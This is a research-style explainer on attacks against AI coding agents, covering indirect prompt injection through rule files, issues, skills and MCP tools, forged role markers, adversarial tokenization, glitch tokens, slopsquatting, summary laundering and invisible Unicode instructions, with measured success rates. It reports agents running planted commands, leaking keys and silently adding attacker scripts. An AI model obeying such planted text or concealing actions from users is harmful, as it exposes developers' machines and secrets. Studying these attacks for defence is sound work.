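# Attacks on AI coding tools that exploit how language models read text

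## How AI coding tools read a project and who can write to what they read

AI coding tools use a large language model to help people write and maintain software. Given some text or code, the model predicts a likely continuation, which may be an explanation, a correction or a command to run. A coding assistant suggests or explains code and leaves the actions to the developer. In a coding agent, the model also reads files, runs commands and installs packages. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot all now work as agents. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) place the shift to agents in 2024, after inline code completion from 2020 and chat-based tools from 2022.

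To be useful, AI coding tools have to read a lot of text that the developer did not write, such as other people's code, documentation, bug reports, error messages, and package names. Strangers can write to many of these sources, so an attacker can try to steer the tool by exploiting how its model handles text, without breaking into anything.

### From "fix this bug" to a changed file

When a developer types "fix this bug" into a coding agent, those words are a small part of what the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order in which Codex assembles the full input. Codex starts with a system message, definitions of the tools the model may call, and general instructions. It then adds a description of the sandbox that limits what commands can touch, any standing instructions from the developer's settings and the project's files, and a note on the current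 folder. The developer's message comes last. Most of these items carry a role that indicates how much weight they should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Standing instructions from the project's files have the "user" role, the same as the developer's own message.

A tokeniser then converts all of this into one long sequence of tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. Each token has a number that identifies it in the model's vocabulary. The model receives this sequence as its context. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in one call.

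The model's output is either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Documentation from Anthropic follows a request to repair failing tests through four passes:

1. The model's output requests a run of the test suite. The program around the model, often called the harness, runs it and adds the result, three failures, to the context.
2. The model's output requests the source file and the test file, and the harness adds the contents of both.
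3. The model's output requests an edit and a second test run, and the tests pass.
4. The model produces a closing message without a tool request, which ends the loop.

A larger task can take dozens of successive tool calls. The context grows throughout, because each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous prompt. A sentence from a file read in the second pass is therefore still in the context when the model requests a command in the twentieth.

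When the context nears its limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. This can lose instructions from early in the conversation, so Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file that Claude Code inserts with every request. An attacker who can write to that file can therefore plant an instruction that may outlast one the developer typed earlier in the conversation.

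How much of this the developer sees depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the developer could run in a terminal. In manual mode, it asks before editing files or running shell commands. In auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, it rarely asks, and a separate classifier checks most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, but tools from outside providers must enforce their own limits.

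### Rule files, skills, connected tools and build servers

A rule file is a project file whose text an agent loads as guidance. The most common shared format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects use. It has no required fields and consists of ordinary text about build steps, tests and coding style. Large projects keep several of these files, and the one nearest to the edited file takes precedence, although the developer's typed request overrides them all. If the file lists test commands, the agent will try to run them. Developers also import rule files from strangers. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats these imports as a separate supply chain with little checking at any stage.

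Agent skills package guidance for one kind of job, such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder that loads in stages. The name and description of every installed skill enter the system prompt at the start. The agent loads the main instruction file into its context when the skill looks relevant to the task, then loads further files as needed. A skill can also contain scripts, which the agent may run without loading their text into the context. Anthropic recommends that users install skills only from trusted sources and audit any that come from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues report that publishing a skill requires only a text file and a week-old account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with no security review.

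The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A developer connects a server, such as one for GitHub or a calendar. The server offers tools, each with a plain-language description, and the results of each tool call go into the model's context. In July 2026, the project behind the standard reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers can label their tools, for example as read-only, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers stressed in March 2026 that an untrusted server can apply that label to a tool that deletes files. They also argued that risk depends on the whole session, since a tool for searching email may be harmless until the same session contains text from a stranger and a way to send data out.

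Package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, are public catalogues of ready-made code. Anyone with an account can publish there under any name not already taken, and an agent can download and run that code with a single command. Continuous integration (CI) is the automatic building and testing of a project, typically whenever someone proposes a change. CI jobs run on a server and often hold passwords or access tokens. Agents now run in these jobs, with no developer approving each step. In the setup Microsoft (2026) describes, an event on GitHub starts the job, the job copies text from that event into a prompt, and the agent acts on the model's output with access to a shell and the project's secrets.

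### Who writes, and whose agent reads

The danger of a piece of text depends on who can write it and what the tool that reads it can do. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, illustrate this by comparing two kinds of text on GitHub. One is the README, a project's introductory page. The project's maintainers write it, and visitors' agents read it, for example when a developer wants to add the project's code to an application. An attack in a README harms those visitors, and planting one requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users or an intruder with a maintainer's rights.

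An issue is a bug report or request. Anyone with an account can file one, and the maintainers' own agents read it to label it, look for duplicates or start on a fix. Those agents often hold access tokens that let them change the repository, where the project's code is stored. A stranger who can't change the repository can try to use an issue to get an agent to do it for them. Security specialists call a program that can be misused this way a confused deputy.

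Both places can also contain hidden text, which a model receives but a person viewing the page does not see. HTML comments are the simplest example. GitHub leaves them out of the displayed page, but an agent that fetches the raw text receives them.

| Where text enters | Who can write there | Whose tool reads it | What that tool may typically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and project documentation | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Visitors' assistants and agents | Suggest code; as an agent, edit files and run commands on the visitor's machine |
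| Source code, comments and file names | The same people, plus authors of any code the project copies in | The agent of anyone who opens the project | Edit files, run commands and tests |
| Rule files | Maintainers; authors of shared files that developers import | The agent of anyone who opens the project | Take the text as guidance for the whole session; run listed commands |
| Agent skills | Anyone who publishes one | The agent of whoever installs it | Follow its instructions and run its scripts |
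| Issues, pull requests (proposed changes) and comments | On a public project, anyone with an account | The maintainers' triage, review, CI and coding agents | Label issues, post reviews, change code; in CI, use a shell near secrets |
| Command output, error messages and logs | Whoever controls the program or the data it processes | The agent that ran the command | Choose the next command on the strength of the output |
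| Web pages | Anyone with a website | An agent that searches or browses | Anything else the session allows |
| MCP tool descriptions and results | The server's operator; for results, also the authors of the data it fetches | Any agent connected to the server | Call that server's tools and others in the same session |
| Package names and descriptions | Anyone with a registry account | An agent that looks for or installs a dependency | Download the package and run its code |

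The last column gives common arrangements, but products differ. GitHub's documentation, as of April 2026, describes a stricter arrangement for Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. Only people with write access can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else. It can push to only one branch, and a human must review and merge the result. A stranger's issue can still reach the agent if a maintainer assigns it, but GitHub removes HTML comments first. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a more permissive arrangement, in which users of the GitHub MCP server grant blanket access to act on their behalf. An agent that reads a public issue may therefore also be able to read the user's private repositories.

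### Indirect prompt injection and the attack success rate

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a firm that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and can do this without access to the firm's system. The method is the same with a coding agent, but the result can be a command run on somebody's computer instead of a wrong score.

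Models do not reliably separate instructions from the material they are working on, but they also do not follow every planted instruction. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, reports that version 0.28.0 of GitHub Copilot Chat could follow instructions contained only in a file's name. The attack failed on some attempts, which Tenable attributed to randomness in the model's output or to other protections.

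Researchers therefore repeat an attack many times and report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's goal was reached, as the study defines it. Liu and colleagues gave assistants a poisoned rule file and an ordinary coding task, then recorded the commands that the assistants executed. Their percentage is not comparable to one from a study that counts a model's written agreement to run a command, because getting a model to agree is easier than getting an assistant to execute the command.

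An attack with a low success rate can still pose a high risk if the attacker can try again. With a success rate *p* per attempt and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5% per attempt, fifty attempts give about a 92% chance. Real attempts against one agent are rarely independent, since a model that resists a given text once will often resist it again, so the formula illustrates the risk of repeated attempts but doesn't reliably predict the chance of success.

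### Model quirks and ordinary software flaws

AI coding tools also have conventional security flaws, and news reports tend not to distinguish these from weaknesses in how the model reads text. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an attack would still work if the model never acted on instructions it found in a file, never misread odd characters and never invented a package. If it would, the flaw is in ordinary software.

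MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, had a fault of this sort. According to the NSA, it accepted unverified input, and an attacker could use crafted messages to run code through it until version 0.14.1 fixed this. Liu and colleagues describe another fault in Claude Code, where a poisoned configuration file triggered code before the developer had seen the dialog that asks whether to trust the project. Nakibly and Babo found a third kind in their data and excluded it. In these cases, a badly written CI job pastes text from an issue straight into a shell command, and the shell runs it without any model being involved.

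David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database. Engineers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the text and the command separate whatever the text contains. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category for data.

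Many real attacks combine a quirk of the language model with a design fault in the tool. In one attack on GitHub Copilot, instructions in a project's source files led the assistant to change the editor's settings so that terminal commands ran without the developer's approval. The attack relied on the model's tendency to follow planted text and on a design fault that let Copilot change its own approval settings. Maloyan and Namiot report that Microsoft corrected the fault in August 2025 by requiring an explicit action from the user. The fix closes this route to the terminal but does not change the model's tendency to follow planted text.

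### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about these attacks varies widely in strength. A claim is speculative when it follows from what people know about language models but nobody has published a test of it. It is demonstrated in research when someone has carried out the attack on a real model or product under controlled conditions and reported the result. It is observed in use when someone has found the attack outside a laboratory, aimed at people who had not agreed to take part.

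An entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (a CVE) normally belongs in the middle grade, because it shows that an attack is possible but is little evidence of whether criminals use it. A claim can move up if there is evidence that attackers have used the method. For example, eSecurity Planet's trade-press report *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes how researchers used crafted issue descriptions to make Claude Code expose credentials in a GitHub workflow. It also reports that, according to Anthropic, attackers had exploited some variants before disclosure.

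An attack counts as observed in use even if it may have failed. Instructions planted in a public issue prove that someone attempted an attack, but often only an agent's owner has the logs that could show whether the agent followed them.

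## Theory: properties of language models that an attacker can use

Most attacks that exploit how a coding tool reads text rely on one of five properties of language models. Models receive instructions and data in a single sequence. They process text as code points and tokens, while people see rendered characters. They produce plausible names that may not exist. Their output can depend on details that do not change what a program does. How much a passage influences the output depends on its position and the length of the context. Each property predicts a kind of attack, but some of these attacks remain speculative in coding tools.

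### Instructions and data share one sequence

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, write a coding agent as a function of four inputs:

*Y* = *A*(*s*, *q*, *r*, *C*)

A coding agent *A* generates code *Y* = *A*(*s*, *q*, *r*, *C*), where *s* is the system prompt, *q* is the developer's request, *r* is the rule file and *C* is any other context, such as source files and documentation. An attacker who adds a sentence to the rule file changes *r* to *r′*, and the agent then computes *A*(*s*, *q*, *r′*, *C*) in the same way. None of the inputs records its author, so the attacker's sentence has the same form as sentences the developer wrote. The attacker does not need to know *s*, *q* or *C*.

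The formula leaves out the role markers that a model's chat template (its formatting rules) attaches to each message. These markers record the channel through which text arrived, but they don't distinguish a genuine web page from a forged one, because both arrive as tool output. Some tools keep even less information about where text came from. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) intercepted the network traffic of leading coding assistants and found that the assistants sent the model flat strings of code and instructions, with no record of who had written which part.

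This property leads us to expect indirect prompt injection, because an instruction anywhere in the input may affect the output as if the developer had typed it. *ASIDE* (2025) uses the SEP score, which measures how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. The SEP dataset has 9,160 pairs, each with an instruction and some data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to either the instruction or the data. A model scores well if it carries out probes in the instruction and ignores them in the data. The probes do not imitate a trusted role, so a good score is only weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who imitates one.

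Role labels help less than they could because models rely on them too little. For *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to predict a text's role from the internal activations of four open models. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in different role labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they then labelled text written by real users as tool output, the classifiers still gave it a 76–88% probability of being user text. The models' internal representation of a speaker's role therefore depended mostly on how the text sounded.

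The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to send out a secret file, using the same command in different framings. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly. In another test, they added fake reasoning in the model's own style. This raised the success rate to 56–70%, while a planted command without it worked 0–2% of the time on all but one model.

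### Forged role markers

An attacker can also imitate the markers. Many models use reserved tokens as markers, and only the chat template should insert them. If the characters of a marker appear in a file, the tokeniser should split them into ordinary tokens, but some common serving software converts them into the reserved token.

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving models identical text in both encodings, controlling for the extra tokens that splitting creates. On three of four open-weight model families, attacks succeeded 39 to 66 percentage points more often with reserved tokens. For one type of attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 97.8% with reserved tokens and 39.7% without them. The corresponding gap on Qwen3-8B was only 8 points, because the model often detected the forged turn from the text alone as it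 reasoned. Suppressing that reasoning widened the gap to 50 points.

Splitting the markers is therefore a useful but incomplete defence. A standard tokeniser option splits only the tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues found that, in 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the option misses the markers around tool output. With the defence in place, an attacker who searched for alternative spellings still achieved a success rate within 2 to 12 points of the rate without it.

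The results above concern self-hosted models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models, where forged markers reach the model as ordinary text. They combined the markers with text that sounded like a user's request. In a simple test with harmless tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

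The researchers also used AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agents, to compare planted requests with the same requests from the user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the malicious tasks when they were planted and 28.6% when they came from the user, so its refusals depended on the task and hardly on the source. The researchers could insert any characters into a tool's output, but a real product might filter them. Forged markers therefore work on commercial models in test agents, but their success against a particular coding tool is speculative until someone tests it.

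### Characters, glyphs and token splits

A person reading a file sees glyphs, the shapes on a screen, while a tokeniser processes code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters. Some code points have no visible glyph, and others have nearly identical ones, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters that both look like "a". The text a model receives can therefore differ from what a reviewer sees in the same file. Attackers should be able to use this difference to hide text from reviewers, and researchers have measured how often models follow instructions written in invisible characters.

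Look-alike characters can also weaken an attack. Zhan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chang and colleagues rewrote forged role markers in look-alike characters. The attack's success rate on a Qwen3 model fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, although the text would have looked almost the same to a person.

The tokeniser then groups the characters into tokens, and one string can be grouped in many ways. The five-letter word "token" has four gaps between letters, and a split may or may not cut at each one, which gives 2^4 = 16 possible splits if every piece is in the vocabulary. A string of *n* letters has up to 2^(*n* − 1) splits, so a twenty-letter identifier could have 524,288.

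A text can be split into tokens in many ways, but a model normally receives just one of these splits. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, most models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and merges pairs in a fixed order learned from a body of text. The same text therefore always produces the same tokens. According to *The Tokens Remember* (2026), other splits of the same text lead to different computation inside the model.

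Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, showed that splitting text into tokens in a nonstandard way can defeat safety training. On a short quiz, the accuracy of three small open models fell only gradually as the splits moved away from the standard one, so the models still processed much of the meaning. Refusals were less robust. When the researchers searched for splits of harmful requests that made a compliant answer likely, Llama 3's score for giving useful harmful answers rose from 0.023 to 0.275 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on one set of requests. The researchers suggest that initial training spreads meaning across many splits, while the much smaller safety training covers mainly the standard one.

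This attack is speculative inside coding tools, because someone who plants text in a repository can't choose how the tool's tokeniser splits it. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't work on services that accept only text, and their search also needs the model's output probabilities. For systems that accept tokens directly, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) proposes training models on varied splits.

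### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that a model handles badly, often because it was rare in the training data. *GlitchMiner* (2024) traces interest in these tokens to the discovery that the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" caused strange output. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one test on 17.2% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.9%.

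Many of these failures are probably harmless, since a model can miscount the letters in a word and still use it correctly. Others change what the model takes a word to mean. In one example, a model received the name of an icon library as a single glitch token and described a fort-building game. It described the library correctly when the name contained a space.

Tang and colleagues warn that such errors could spread if glitch tokens appear in code identifiers. An attacker might choose a function name that an agent cannot copy accurately, so that the agent's search or edit misses the function. This is speculative, because their experiments test a repair and include no attack on a coding tool. The repair splits the affected string into different tokens, and it fixed an average of 85% of glitch tokens across ten models.

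### Plausible names for packages that do not exist

A model writes code by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, and that step doesn't check whether a package name exists. Wang and colleagues attribute hallucination in general to this reliance on statistical patterns. Package names are especially easy to invent because developers often build them from familiar parts, such as the names of a service and a programming language. A model can assign a high probability to a new combination of these parts even if nobody has published a package under that name.

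In slopsquatting, an attacker exploits language models' tendency to invent package names by registering one of those names. The attack depends on the name recurring, because a name that appears only once is of little use to the attacker. Repetition is plausible because the same learned probabilities produce the answers for everyone who uses a given model. If a model suggests a particular nonexistent package in one of every 1,000 relevant answers, the name will appear about 100 times in 100,000 such answers. Researchers have studied the real rates by generating code and checking the package names against registries.

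In the "package hallucination attack" of Wang and colleagues, the attacker first publishes a malicious package and then plants text in a rule file that leads the agent to use it. The model does not have to invent anything, so the attack relies on the model reading instructions and data in a single sequence.

### Details that do not change what a program does

If a developer renames a variable consistently, the program normally behaves as before. A model's output may still change, because names in its training data carried information about the code around them. For example, code near a variable named for a quick test tends to differ from code near one named for a live payment system.

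The predicted attack is context poisoning with ordinary code. Štorek and colleagues describe a harmless edit as a transformation *g* that rewrites a piece of code *c* without changing what it does. The attacker looks for an edit that makes the model produce worse code, such as code that lacks a check on user input. The edited code contains no instructions to the model, so a filter for suspicious instructions won't detect it.

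There are far too many combinations of edits to try them all, but Štorek and colleagues found a regularity that narrows the search. Let α(*c*) be the model's confidence in its output, which they measure by the average log-probability of the output tokens. If edits *g*₁ and *g*₂ each lower confidence, applying both tends to lower it further:

α(*g*₁*g*₂(*c*)) ≤ min(α(*g*₁(*c*)), α(*g*₂(*c*)))

Language models tend to make more mistakes when they are less confident, so an attacker can test single edits and then combine those that reduce confidence most. This tendency has exceptions, but it was strong in both of the code-generation datasets the researchers tested. They also got GitHub Copilot to suggest vulnerable code by renaming one variable, though GitHub has since addressed that case. The attacker in their scenario needs permission to change the project's code, which is harder to get than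 an account that can file issues.

### Position, length and summaries

A passage's influence varies with its position in a long context. Ye and colleagues found that models identify text less strongly as part of the system prompt the further it is from the start, even when more system labels are inserted. This may explain why long system prompts lose influence. Length can also hinder an attacker. Wang and colleagues report that the surrounding text in a long rule file weakens the effect of a planted sentence. An attacker might therefore place or repeat text where it has the most influence. An attacker might also fill the context until the developer's rules lose influence, though this remains speculative for coding tools.

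Long sessions give attackers another opportunity when the tool replaces old messages with a summary, a step called compaction. The tool has to choose what to keep before it knows the next request, and each later summary builds on the previous one, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. A summary also rewrites the messages in another voice, which can make an open question read as settled, according to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026). The most useful change for an attacker is that the summary no longer shows who wrote what.

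In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the summarising code and prompts of nine open-source coding agents. Five of them (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) turn the conversation into one plain string before summarising it and mark each speaker with a text label. They do not neutralise similar labels inside files or web pages. When a document contained a forged approval with a user label, their summaries recorded it as the user's own in 87–100% of trials. The other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue) keep each message's role in a separate field, and the error appeared in none of their summaries.

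In every trial, pi's summaries recorded the forged line regardless of its position or the session's length, even with about 908,000 tokens of context. An agent given the summary ran the attacker's command in five of five trials with about 26,000 tokens of context, but in only two of five with 263,000. A genuine approval from the user produced the same results at both lengths, so the drop does not show that the agent detected the forgery. These samples are small, but they suggest that a long context makes an agent less likely to act on any one line in its memory.

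Keeping roles separate during summarising solves only part of the problem, because the tool must then give the summary itself a role. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the tool inserted the summary as a user message. A security system that decides what an agent may do by reading the user's request could therefore mistake the summary for part of that request.

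In a simulated banking task, the user named the account for a rent payment, and a planted notice gave the attacker's account instead. When the permission system read the summary, it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59% with another. It never allowed that payment when it read the user's original words. The experiment did not involve coding, but a coding agent's summary could carry a false package source or server address in the same way.

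### Can training remove the confusion?

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. The main remedies are to train a model to prioritise instructions, mark passages as data or try to detect attacks, but he argues that all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the damage they can do. For example, while a model processes text from a stranger, it should have no more privileges than that stranger.

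Edelman and colleagues show that part of the problem has a simple solution in principle. A two-layer network could find the role of any passage by looking back to the last reserved marker and reading the role that follows it. Models often fail to learn this method because style and formatting identify the speaker almost perfectly in ordinary training data. The weakness appears only when an attacker makes those clues misleading.

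Models also show signs of growing robustness. Plain planted commands failed almost every time on most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested. Fei and colleagues found that recent models often flag injected instructions when they summarise a session.

The disagreement is over what the models have learned. Ye and colleagues argue that they have memorised familiar attacks but still do not track who is speaking, which would explain why the same command succeeds in a different style. Edelman and colleagues found support for this when they trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist text that merely sounded like another role. The model remained vulnerable to forged markers in its own format, and training against forged markers gave no protection against misleading style. These results show that narrow training transfers poorly, but Edelman and colleagues accept that broader training might entirely solve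 the kind of impersonation they studied.

A theorem by Fei and colleagues identifies a limit that better training cannot remove. It applies to any system that sees only text and has no separate information about who wrote it. Let *p*_L be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Then:

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

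*P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far they differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The system's chance of accepting a record is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the text, and the average of any such number differs by at most TV between the two distributions. If the distance is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, the system accepts both equally often.

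The theorem leaves much more room for progress against planted instructions than against false data, since legitimate text rarely orders an agent to ignore its user. A project's documentation, however, might give a malicious download address in exactly the form a genuine address would take, and no amount of training on text would enable a model to distinguish the two. The tool would need evidence from outside the text, such as a signature that identifies the author.

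Changes to the model's architecture can supply some of that outside information. Several research groups have attached a role to every token and report better resistance to injection, but Edelman and colleagues note that none of them tested forged markers. Such a design could reliably separate the developer's request from a web page, but it would give a genuine page and a forged one the same role.

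## Experiments with invisible characters and unusual tokens

Researchers have tested how models respond to invisible characters and glitch tokens, usually by sending text directly to a model. Few tests used a real coding tool, which can weaken or strengthen the effect of either.

### How text reaches a model without appearing on screen

Two kinds of Unicode character can carry a hidden message. The first kind, tag characters, includes a counterpart for each letter, digit and punctuation mark in plain English text. Unicode introduced tag characters to label the language of a passage and later deprecated that use, but they remain valid. If a writer replaces each character of a sentence with its tag counterpart, the sentence becomes invisible on screen.

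Zero-width characters take up no space and normally control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. Because computers store all text as zeros and ones, a writer can encode a message with two of these characters, using one for 0 and the other for 1.

Rashidi (2026) explains in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that common fonts have no shape for tag characters, so programs show nothing in their place, not even the empty box that often marks an unknown character. Most tokenisers can still represent these characters because they start from bytes, the units in which computers store text.

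Rashidi also planted instructions in eight ways in the tool information that an MCP server sends. A keyword filter missed four of them, and only the version written in tag characters was also missing from the approval screen, which Rashidi simulated by deleting invisible characters. The test did not involve a model. It shows that hidden text can get through the protocol, but not what a real product displays or how a model responds.

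Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested how 235 control and formatting characters appeared in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It kept 130 as invisible but warned that some of these could show up in other editors.

### From Trojan Source to the Rules File Backdoor

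The idea of hiding things from code reviewers is older than coding agents. In 2021, Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* showed that a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can process different logic from what a reviewer sees. The attack uses the control characters that let left-to-right and right-to-left scripts share a line. Most programming languages allow these characters inside comments and quoted text, where an attacker can use them to change the order in which parts of a line appear.

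One Python example appears to subtract money from a bank account, but a command that looks like part of a comment ends the function early, so the balance stays at 100 instead of falling to 50. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in twelve languages. In *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* (2023), they recommend that editors and code-hosting sites display these invisible characters. GitHub announced a warning of this kind in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* in October 2021.

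Look-alike letters can also get past reviewers. *Detecting malicious Unicode*, on daniel.haxx.se, describes a test on curl, a widely used data transfer program. A contributor proposed a change in which one letter of a web address was a look-alike, and neither the reviewers nor the automated checks detected it.

Trojan Source does not involve a language model, but coding agents give it a new target. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that the command a developer approves for an agent could differ from the one shown on the screen.

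Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* traces the later use of hidden instructions for models to a demonstration by Riley Goodside in January 2024. Karliner's *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (March 2025) applied the method to rule files. Karliner's employer, the security company Pillar Security, called the attack the "Rules File Backdoor".

The Pillar researchers wrote a Cursor rule file that looked harmless but contained invisible instructions. They then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent added a script from a site the attacker controlled and did not mention it in its reply. The hidden text presented the script as a security requirement and told the model not to mention it. The researchers also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot. They gave no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked.

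Cursor replied that users were responsible for the risk and maintained that position after receiving more detail. GitHub initially answered that users must review the suggestions they accept. On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced a warning on its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people who view a file there, but the hidden text remains in the copy that an agent reads.

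*Amp Code*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how hidden tag characters made Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, leak a secret key. Sourcegraph began to clean the agent's input after the June 2025 report.

*Scary Agent Skills*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, describes adding invisible instructions to a genuine skill from OpenAI. Claude Code ran the planted shell command, with automatic approval switched on for that tool. The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model. On 10 February 2026, about a week after the first test, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden text and refused. The blogger could not tell whether Anthropic had made this change deliberately, and found no such protection for skills on Anthropic's chat site.

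### Reverse CAPTCHA: decoding with and without a hint

These demonstrations do not show how often a model acts on invisible text by itself. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured this in March 2026 with 30 trivia questions. Each question contained an invisible instruction to reply with a word other than the correct answer. A response counted as compliance if it contained the hidden word and not the correct answer.

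Graves wrote the instructions in two encodings, tag characters and zero-width characters. The zero-width version needed eight invisible characters for each letter. For each encoding, there were four conditions:

- The model received no hint.
- The system prompt named the invisible characters and stated that they hid an instruction.
- The system prompt also gave the full decoding rules.
- The system prompt gave the full rules, and the hidden text told the model to ignore all previous instructions.

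A control condition used the same questions without hidden text. Graves tested five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs. Most combinations of model, tool setting and condition had about 90 outputs. The compliance rates given below are averages across both encodings and all four hint conditions.

| Model | Without code execution | With code execution |
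|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Code execution made such a difference because the models could write a short program to decode the message. Without it, they had to recognise the letters from the tokens alone.

The hints had an even larger effect than the averages suggest. With no hint and no code execution, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With code execution but no hint, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. With both code execution and a hint, Claude Opus 4 complied in every trial with tag characters and in 48–68% of trials with zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 complied in 69–70% of trials with zero-width characters but stayed near zero with tag characters.

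The rates without hints are the relevant ones for an attacker who can only plant text in a file. That attacker can't write to the system prompt, where Graves put the hints, and a visible hint in the file could alert a reviewer. The rates with hints mainly show that a model can decode the text when asked. An attacker who controls a tool description or can add a little visible text falls between these two cases. In the Amp test, a short visible phrase before the hidden text made the attack more reliable.

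The effect of the adversarial wording is harder to judge. Claude Sonnet 4 complied more often with it (59.6%) than with a plain hidden request (43.7%), while Claude Opus 4 complied less often (23.9% against 32.0%). However, every adversarial case included full decoding rules, while some plain cases gave only a partial hint or none. This difference could explain Sonnet's increase, and it means the comparison probably understates Opus's resistance to the adversarial wording.

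In the control condition, accuracy ranged from 62% to 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 82% to 62% when it could run code, which Graves attributes to long answers that caused errors in the automatic grading. Similar errors could have affected the compliance rates, but they are too small to explain the gap between rates near zero and rates of 100%.

### Why a later experiment found much higher rates

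Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) used tag characters for a harmless purpose in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*. A teacher hides an instruction in an assignment, and a student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot gets an answer that contains a telltale phrase. Although the researchers gave the models no decoding hints, they rated Claude 3 to 4, several generations of Gemini, Grok 4 Fast and the largest Qwen3 model as complying every time.

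Those ratings rely partly on vendors' announcements and other people's reports, but a second set of tests in August 2026 used only the researchers' own trials. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden instruction in all six of their trials.

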